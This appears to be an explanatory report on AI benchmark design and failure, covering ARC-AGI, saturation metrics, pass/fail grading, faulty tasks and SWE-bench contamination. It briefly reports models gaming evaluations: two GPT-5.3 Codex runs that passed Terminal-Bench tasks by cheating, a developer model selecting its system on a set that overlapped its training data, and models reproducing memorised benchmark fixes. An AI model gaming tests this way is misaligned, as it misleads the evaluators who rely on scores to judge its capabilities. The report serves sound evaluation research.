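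The training that did help was closely tied to one scaffold. When Xiao and colleagues moved 35 of the trained models into the well-designed reference scaffold, their average score fell from 19.8% to 2.6%. The same change raised the score of the maker's own instruction-trained model from 30.2% to 37.8%. The small models had evidently learned to use particular software, in addition to or instead of learning to do the tasks.

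Goodhart's law also applied within the experiment. Developers could read one set of tasks in full and check candidates against a second set that returned only a score. GPT-6 Astra relied on the second set, but Qwen3.8-max often chose its final system by its results on the first, which had also supplied the training data. A higher score on that set could mean that a new version was better or that it had memorised more.

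Further rounds of work added little. The first version that a developer model tested typically produced about three-quarters of the total gain, and it was the largest improvement in 25 of the 28 successful runs that Xiao and colleagues reviewed. Even the best developer model had difficulty improving a system it had already improved, though a day may be too short for a long series of improvements.

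### Prize money and the ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI series gives a longer record of how people respond to a test. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

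The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version. The winning program tried combinations of small hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all the examples, then ran that combination on the new grid. Most entrants used this approach for the next three years.

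Chollet and Mike Knoop then set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which offered more than $1 million in 2024. The winning entry scored 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on a puzzle's examples, usually with rotated or recoloured copies, before it answers. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. The team with that score chose not to publish its code, which the rules required, so it didn't win.

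The prize probably sped up this work, but it wasn't the only influence, since open models were also improving. OpenAI's o3 passed the winning score in the same month without entering the contest.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each. In May, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), o3 scored 53.0% on the first version at its medium setting but only 3.0% on the second. No model did better, and the foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. Progress was fast after that:

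- The 2025 contest winner scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, as ARC Prize reported.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026.
- Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.
- Four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest. The best was Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model entry, at 91.25%, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

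Contest entries have to run offline, so entrants can't call the largest commercial models. This pushes them towards small, specialised systems. The 2025 winners used a model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on synthetic puzzles. In 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. A high score from such a specialised system is poor evidence of general ability.

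The large commercial models may have had special preparation too. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained them on enough similar puzzles to cover much of the test. A model can write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, it has practised nearly every kind of puzzle.

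There is one piece of direct evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think had seen the ARC format before. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, and the ARC Prize Foundation's prompt gave the model only the numbers, without mentioning ARC. In its reasoning, the model still correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This doesn't show how much the earlier exposure raised its score.

### Games without instructions

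ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would be less useful.

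Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, though a typical player might not finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs to finish a level, compared with a human baseline:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2$$

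If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Squaring the ratio makes trying everything at random a poor strategy. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. Agents get a small bonus for beating the human baseline, and later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

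The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. An agent that matched the human baseline on the first, deliberately easy level of every game and finished no others would score nearly 7%, so the models hardly got beyond the opening levels. The exact figures depend on the edition of the rules. In March, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April edition of the paper uses a player nearer the middle as the baseline, and Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%.

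### Arguments over the scaffold

The foundation decided that official scores should come from models without specially built scaffolds. It wanted to measure a model's intelligence without including that of the people who had prepared it for the games. To demonstrate the problem, it released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

The foundation had also hired researchers to build more general scaffolds using three of the public games, then tried these scaffolds on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% in a scaffold from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold. The foundation concluded that success on games the builders had seen doesn't carry over to new ones. The Decoder likewise describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar.

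That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the game with the 97.1% score isn't among the three that the paper lists as the researchers' starting point. The scaffold may have worked on one new game and failed on another. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and work the controls, since it played one game almost perfectly with the right scaffold.

By summer, people were arguing about the official setup, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two of its own settings and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. One setting kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, which the official setup discarded after each action. The other summarised older parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off.

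Chollet accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them. He continued to object to scaffolds built for the test. The foundation now reports two scores for some models, one from a standard setup and one with the maker's own memory features:

| Model | Reported | Standard setup | With maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Mar 2026 | Below 1% | – |
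| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Dec 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Dec 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Dec 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Memory seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup at its highest reasoning setting, but 96.7% with memory features at its lowest reasoning setting.

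It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Models tended either to fail to understand a game or, once they understood it, to play it about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected them to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The squared penalty therefore affects the best models less than its designers expected.

The 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, a ranking that left out the run's cost would be misleading, but ARC Prize does publish it.

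### How scaffold tricks end up in models

One reply to the criticism of narrow scaffolds is that their best ideas are later used elsewhere. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Outside researchers first got models to do this by changing the prompt, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do it.

SWE-agent's developers later released mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code that give the model an ordinary command line and none of SWE-agent's special commands. With 2025 models, it solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, so those models no longer needed a special viewer and editor to do well. SWE-agent had still been useful because it made weaker models more capable and *SWE-smith* used it to produce training examples.

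ARC-AGI-3 may be going through the same process. In a round that closed at the end of June 2026, Tufa Labs won the foundation's first mid-contest prize for this version with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing its own map readers, maze solvers and planners when the foundation gave it a place to run code. This doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from scaffold research, because a model trained heavily on programming might do the same without it.

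The reply applies only to general ideas, since nobody would want a model to absorb STeP's rule about one forum's web addresses. A model can also absorb a test in a less welcome way, by training on its format. Opus 5, the first Claude model developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored about 30% on it, far more than earlier models. ARC Prize credited better reasoning. The Decoder points out that Anthropic could also have trained on similar games, though there is no proof that it did.

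Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, and its Witness score was statistically level with those of two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on one type of game would produce this pattern, but two games are limited evidence, and Ning's test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

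### Do checkable tasks explain uneven ability?

Agents are much better at some kinds of work than at others, which *ARC-AGI-3* attributes to how developers train them. A reasoning model can automate a field if it has enough knowledge of the field and receives exact feedback on whether its answers are right. Software tests provide that feedback for code, and proof checkers do so for mathematics. Such feedback is harder to get for negotiation or career advice.

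*SWE-Gym* and *SWE-smith* support part of this explanation, since tasks with automatic graders made models better at similar tasks. Claw-Eval-Live, the test based on popular add-ons, also supports part of it, since models did far better at repairing files and software than at human-resources tasks.

But programs also check much of the human-resources work in that test. A field can be checkable even if no one has built training environments for it. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that these environments are expensive and that companies will build them first where they expect a return. If so, investment explains some of what people attribute to checkability. Software also has other advantages, such as the huge amount of public code and AI developers' own use of coding agents.

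Checkability also explains less of the variation within a field. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Engineers can test that code and measure its speed, yet it had the lowest success rate of the three. The coding tasks may be harder, and the figures don't separate difficulty from the kind of work. In *CoEvoBench*, all five tests had automatic scores, but training improved results much more on conversations that involved tools and memory than on long command-line jobs.

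Researchers can measure progress most easily on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so agents might be better or worse at other tasks than recorded results suggest.

The focus on checkable tasks probably explains a good part of agents' lead in code and mathematics, and less of the unevenness elsewhere. A fair test would take two neglected fields of similar difficulty, build graders and training environments for only one, and see whether agents' abilities in the two diverge. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the graded half of this experiment. Its games have exact rules and automatic scores, and within nine months of their release the best standard score rose from below 1% to 81.2%. But there is no equally hard set of problems without an automatic grader to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much of that rise came from work aimed at the benchmark and how much from general improvement in the models.

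## When is a benchmark saturated, and why does it happen?

GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it uses its developer's memory features, so that version of the test has almost no room left to measure improvement. Saturation is usually less clear. Several models score within a few points of each other below 100%, and people disagree about whether the test is still useful.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its best models score too close together to tell apart statistically and near the highest score the test allows. If their scores are close together but not near that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new method may raise scores again. In their slides on the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first ARC-AGI test as an example, since its scores rose quickly in 2024 after years of slow progress.

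This definition does not depend on human performance. A test can still rank two models that both beat people if their scores differ clearly.

### An index of saturation

An agent that passes 80% of 500 tasks would probably get a slightly different score on another 500 tasks of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. Akhtar and colleagues compare it with the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard. With the two scores written as fractions, $s_1$ and $s_5$, the standard error of the gap is

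$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of tasks. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range $R$, which they then turn into an index between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta} \qquad\qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to chance. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

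Their default for $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the square root of the number of tasks, $n$, although $n$ itself would be the natural choice. The benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to dominate the results. They chose the square root as a compromise and don't estimate it from how much information the tasks provide.

It makes a big difference. Suppose the first model scores 81% and the fifth 77% on a test with 500 tasks:

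| | Default: $n_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$ | Full size: $n_{\text{eff}} = 500$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 12.2 points | 2.6 points |
| $R$ | 0.33 | 1.55 |
| $S$ | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Label | High | Low |

The same two scores therefore give opposite labels. When Akhtar and colleagues switched all their benchmarks to the full size, the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. So the index is useful for comparing benchmarks, but a single value such as 0.90 means little.

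The labels also don't match ordinary significance tests. At the usual 95% level, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an $S$ of about 0.02. The 0.09 in the table would therefore be labeled "low saturation" even though the gap could still be due to chance.

A further problem is that the formula treats the models as if each had taken a separate test, when in fact they all attempt the same tasks. A paired test makes use of this by counting only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. If the first agent alone passes $b$ tasks and the second alone passes $c$, the difference is significant roughly when

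$$|b - c| > 1.96\sqrt{b + c}$$

In the example, the agents pass 405 and 385 tasks, a lead of 20. That lead is significant if they disagree on 60 tasks, where the threshold is about 15, but not if they disagree on 160, where it is about 25. Readers can't tell which case applies from the scores alone, and not every leaderboard publishes results for each task. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied paired tests to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro and found that four of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate reliably.

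The index measures how close the top models' scores are to one another, but it also leaves out the second half of the definition. The true ceiling of most tests is unknown, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far instead, which automatically puts the best model at the ceiling. On LiveBench, a test with regularly refreshed questions, the top five models score around 79% and $S$ is 0.99. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five score between 98.2% and 99.2%, yet $S$ is slightly lower, at 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues recognise that LiveBench has probably stagnated, but the index still rates it as more saturated than MATH-500.

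### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-based benchmarks, most taken from the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. The exact count deserves little weight because of the default setting, but bunching at the top is clearly common. Only a handful of the 60 are agent tests, including SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench, so the results mostly describe exam-style tests.

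A team of 23 researchers also recorded each benchmark's properties to see which properties were associated with saturation. When they analyzed all the properties together, a benchmark's age and number of test items were the most consistent predictors.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. A clear link with age appears only in a regression that also includes test size, popularity, answer format and several other properties, and with 60 benchmarks such a regression can pick up chance patterns. Even a firm link wouldn't show that developers had caused saturation by working on the tests, since models also improved in general over the same years.

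The link with test size is partly built into the formula. More items reduce the standard error, which lowers $S$ for the same gap. If the models in the example had scored 81% and 77% on 5,000 tasks instead of 500, the default index would have been 0.71 instead of 0.90. The practical advice still holds, because a longer test detects smaller differences. But the finding doesn't show that the leaders' scores converge more slowly on larger tests.

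Several common precautions, including using written answers instead of multiple choice and keeping test questions private, made no detectable difference to how saturated benchmarks were. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark developers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

That second result is based on only four private benchmarks. Even if secrecy had worked perfectly and all 29 saturated benchmarks were public, a split that extreme would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so a simple count would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Akhtar and colleagues used a more sensitive method, comparing the index values themselves, but four benchmarks are too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from secrecy.

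Private questions are also meant to stop models from scoring well by memorising the answers, so they could be worth having even if scores bunch up just as fast as on public ones.

Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age. This fits the idea that tests with harder and more varied questions take longer to saturate, although the comparison can't separate the effect of expert authorship from other differences between the tests.

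### What pass/fail grading throws away

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The grader times the new query and passes it if the time is below a limit. A query that barely meets the limit gets the same grade as one that is ten times faster. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity and then discard it in this way.

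They argue that much apparent saturation comes from this kind of grading and that the tasks are often still hard enough. To check this, they rescored published runs from several benchmarks under different rules. They sorted the top ten models into tiers, starting a new tier whenever a model was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. More tiers mean the test separates the models better.

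Their clearest result comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests on optimisation problems. The problems have no single correct answer, and better solutions earn more points.

| Rule for scoring the same ALE-Bench runs | Tiers in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Official contest performance | 3 |
| Pass if the run matches the median human contestant | 1 |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 1 |
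| Credit both below and above the median human | 3 |

Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and five models did so on 39 of the 40 problems. The best models therefore differ in how far they exceed the pass mark, which a pass/fail grader doesn't measure.

Raising a benchmark's pass mark can separate the best models again, but any one mark separates models only within a narrow range of ability. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench. When they required a run to match the contest winner, the best recent models split into two tiers, but 89% of the 46 models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem. A mark chosen to separate those older models put the ten best newer ones back into a single tier. Using six marks per problem worked much better, as did a continuous score. The experiment didn't test adding tasks, which a new edition of a benchmark would usually do as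 well as raising the standard.

ALE-Bench is also the case most favourable to finer scoring. On AlgoTune, a test of speeding up numerical programs, giving credit for beating the reference solution raised the number of tiers from two to three. On MLE-bench, the set of Kaggle competitions, finer scoring lowered the number from four to three. Medals still separated the leading agents well, and the extra detail mostly added noise. Finer scoring appears to help mainly when many agents have already passed the mark.

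Dong and colleagues also ran four models on 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks that discard a quantity, changing the tests only to print that quantity. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 156 runs. Under pass/fail scoring, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored lower.

The tied models differed widely in their printed numbers. All of their runs passed a task to speed up a financial calculation, but Opus 5's typical solution made it 10.9 times faster, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. In another task, which was to recover a damaged model, the typical error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. The numbers also made it possible to spot two runs in which GPT-5.3 Codex had passed by cheating, because their results stood out from the rest.

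The finer scores improved the overall ranking much less. Pass/fail grades separated three of the six pairs of models, and the finer scores separated four. The additional pair, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could no longer be told apart when Dong and colleagues looked only at passing runs. With three attempts per task, the experiment shows that models with the same grade can do work of very different quality, but it doesn't show which model is better in general.

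### A score with room above the expert

The alternative that Dong and colleagues propose begins with a check that the result is valid. They call this the gate, $G$, which is 1 for a valid result and 0 otherwise. They then compare the measured quantity $J$, such as speed, with a baseline and with a strong reference solution:

$$s = G \times \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

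Suppose a program takes 60 seconds and an expert's version takes 30. An agent that also gets it down to 30 seconds scores 1. One that gets it down to 15 seconds has doubled the speed twice, so it scores 2. An agent scores 0 if its program is no faster or gives wrong answers.

The logarithm gives each doubling the same weight, whatever units the test uses. The cap of 3 stops a few tasks from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a test of speeding up real software, the expert improved one task by only 0.1%. Without a cap, that task alone would make up a third of the total score.

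The formula excludes cost, which Dong and colleagues recommend reporting separately. The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are statistically tied by pass rate. Among the six with recorded token use, typical token use per run varies sevenfold. For four with standard prices, a typical run costs between $0.44 and $2.47, and the agent with the cheapest typical run uses the model with the highest price per token.

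Many agent tasks have no quantity to grade. A flight, for example, is either cancelled or not. Dong and colleagues found no suitable quantity in their samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from the τ-bench family. Even where a quantity exists, extra performance may have no value to the user. A query that runs once a night doesn't need to run ten times faster than its time limit requires. Graded credit then separates agents by a difference that doesn't matter to users, so it is better for ranking agents than for measuring their usefulness.

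### Four causes of a plateau

When scores level off, the usual response is to build a harder test. That is the right remedy for only one of four possible causes:

| Cause | Observation that would identify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | Agents score as highly on new, unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty | A harder test |
| Coarse grading | Attempts with the same grade differ clearly in speed, accuracy or quality | Finer scoring |
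| Faulty tasks | Correct solutions by experts also fail | Repair or removal |
| Real limit | People succeed under the same conditions, but models fail even with better scaffolds and larger budgets | Keep the test |

A score near 100% doesn't establish mastery by itself. Some models score 99% on MATH-500, but researchers have documented contamination, so part of that score may come from memorization. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games is stronger evidence of mastery because those games were not public. Still, ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The model has therefore mastered a kind of game, but not the full range of exploration and planning that the games are meant to test.

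Faulty tasks are common enough that testers should look for them early. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them, such as missing instructions, unsuitable environments and wrong answers. One kind of faulty task requires the tested agent to look through a project's version history but supplies neither the history nor the program for reading it.

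The 25.7% is a rough figure. Wang and colleagues compared an earlier version of the auditor with repairs that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had made independently. The auditor had found 14 of 21 faults. Only 58% of its reports closely matched one of those repairs, though some of the others also identified real faults. Excluding the tasks the auditor flagged raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%, but this alone doesn't show that those tasks were faulty, because removing difficult but sound tasks would also raise the average.

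Such audits are cheap. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) needs no new runs. It uses models' existing answers to find questions where strong models reject the official answer, so that a person can check that answer. This method works better as models improve. It can also reveal contamination, because a model that often gives official answers that stronger models reject may have learned them from the test.

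A real limit is the hardest cause to establish, because testers can never be sure they have brought out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that part of that benchmark's difficulty came from its official setup. At launch, ARC-AGI-3 had seemed to show a real limit, because the best models failed at games that people had finished, so the tasks were possible. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's memory settings.

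The limit was partly real, since GPT-5.6 Sol still scored under 40% overall with those settings, but GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score within two months. A plateau at a low score may therefore be a reason to keep a benchmark, since the next models' scores may spread out again.

One benchmark can have several of these problems at once. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined the public results for SWE-bench Verified and found that the top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51. Only the remaining 164 tasks could distinguish between them. Paired tests found no significant difference between any two agents ranked next to each other in the top thirty.

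Adding more tasks of the same kind would help little, because the agents tend to succeed on the same ones. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 tasks to separate a typical pair of neighbouring agents near the top. Removing the tasks on which the leading agents all get the same result widens the spread of the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but neighbouring agents remain tied because a paired test already ignores those tasks. New tasks would help if the agents got different results on them and one agent won more often than the other.

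In the 285 tasks, agents seem to have mastered at least the easier work. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators had estimated that 49% of these tasks would take less than 15 minutes. The 51 unsolved tasks may be too hard for the agents, or the grading may be faulty. Annotators had expected a third of them to take more than an hour, which Liu and colleagues treat as evidence that the tasks are mostly hard, not broken. But complicated tasks may also be more likely to have faulty tests, and annotators had expected about seven of the unsolved tasks to take less than 15 minutes. Someone has to read the tasks to settle the question. When OpenAI examined those that models often failed, it found enough faulty tests to stop using the benchmark.

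## Why did the standard coding tests fail one after another?

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice because about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Verified and Pro are both based on the original SWE-bench of 2023, and many of their faults come from its method of creating tasks.

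### Turning a bug report into a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve. Careful programmers also add tests, which are short programs that check whether the software now behaves as it should.

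In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its changes must make the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the average human fix changes 33 lines.

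This method produces realistic tasks with little work, because users and programmers have already written the descriptions, fixes and tests. But the programmer wrote the tests to check one fix, so a different fix can solve the user's problem and still fail the tests.

Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no agent loop. A simple search program chose some files, and the model wrote its changes in one go. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8%.

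The SWE-bench paper also tested for memorised fixes by comparing models' results on issues from before and after the start of 2023. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older issues and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most other models also showed little difference. This was reassuring, but it was weak evidence against memorisation because the models solved so few issues.

### How 1,699 tasks became 500

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work without supervision, which matters under its safety policy. Some tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to ability, so the test could underestimate the models, which is a problem for that purpose.

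OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The maintainers decided to retire the setting and agreed on the exact wording of a warning in a discussion the agent can't see. The hidden test checks for that wording, so an agent that only made the setting work would fail.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 random tasks. Three developers rated the severity of problems with each task's description and tests from 0 to 3, and OpenAI excluded the task if any of them gave a rating of 2 or more. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. After removing 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, OpenAI had about 540 left. It chose 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the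 longest tasks as possible.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on Verified with the best scaffold. Part of that rise could come from an easier mix of tasks, since fewer than 10% of Verified's tasks would take a developer over an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, so Verified's creators had removed many unfair tasks as well as hard ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

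### The February 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. Then progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI re-examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI reports that 59.4% of them had material faults.

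In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests require details that the description never mentions. For example, one task is to add type information to the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that draws the diagrams correctly but chooses another name gets an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

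In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, a fix to the mathematics library sympy resolved three issues with one function. The task describes only one of them, a missing solution to an equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested repair correctly but still failed the tests. The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

Three developers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. Either they missed many problems, or the second group judged more harshly, or both. A reviewer who knows that a strong model keeps failing a task has more reason to suspect the test.

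The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. Such tests accept wrong solutions, so they would mostly affect the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, which the engineers did not review.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, which it first noticed when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests for the web framework Django require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from around Django 4.1.

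OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the answers and had up to 15 turns to elicit information about the task from each model. A judge model rated how much the replies revealed, and in the most serious cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much itself. Each of the three models could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

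The published examples vary in strength as evidence that models had memorized the fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix that skips a database query when the username is missing, but the fix is a two-line check that many programmers might write after reading the issue's title. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The fix deleted that comment, so it appears in the pre-fix code that every agent receives. The quotation proves that Opus had memorized some of Astropy's source, but is weaker evidence that it had memorized the fix.

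In the most convincing example, Gemini wrote out the problem and the corrected line of code when given only the task's identifying number. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised any model's score.

### A score above the ceiling

The audit seems to imply a limit on honest scores. The 59.4% figure covers 82 of the 138 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without outside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

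The best score in February was below that limit. But later that spring Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, and in June its *System Card* (2026) reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks on average, so even if all of those were faulty, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks.

Memorised answers could explain Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. To check, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the human fix and estimate the probability that the solver had memorised it. With a cut-off of 0.7, the check removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each SWE-bench test, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation didn't explain the improvement.

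That is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a better programmer than Opus 4.6, but it doesn't explain how the model passed the faulty tasks. On Verified, 8% to 15% is 40 to 75 tasks, enough to include most or all of the 51. Mythos Preview also did about as well on the flagged tasks as on the rest, while the older models did worse on them. Anthropic acknowledges that this would be consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. A check for copied code could miss a case like `edit_only`, where the model needs to remember only one name.

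Guesswork probably contributed too. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets annotations, and a thorough agent might fix sympy's other two problems without being asked. But Mythos Preview would have had to succeed on more than 60% of the faulty tasks, which blind luck can't explain, although knowing each project's naming habits well might help an agent guess correctly on some of them.

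Or the faults may have been less serious than the audit suggested. OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so an exceptional solver might still complete some of them. It had also selected tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, so o3 may have sometimes solved some of them. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI had put the error rate much lower, at 5% to 10%. At that rate, a model could score 90% to 95%, much closer to what the Mythos models achieved.

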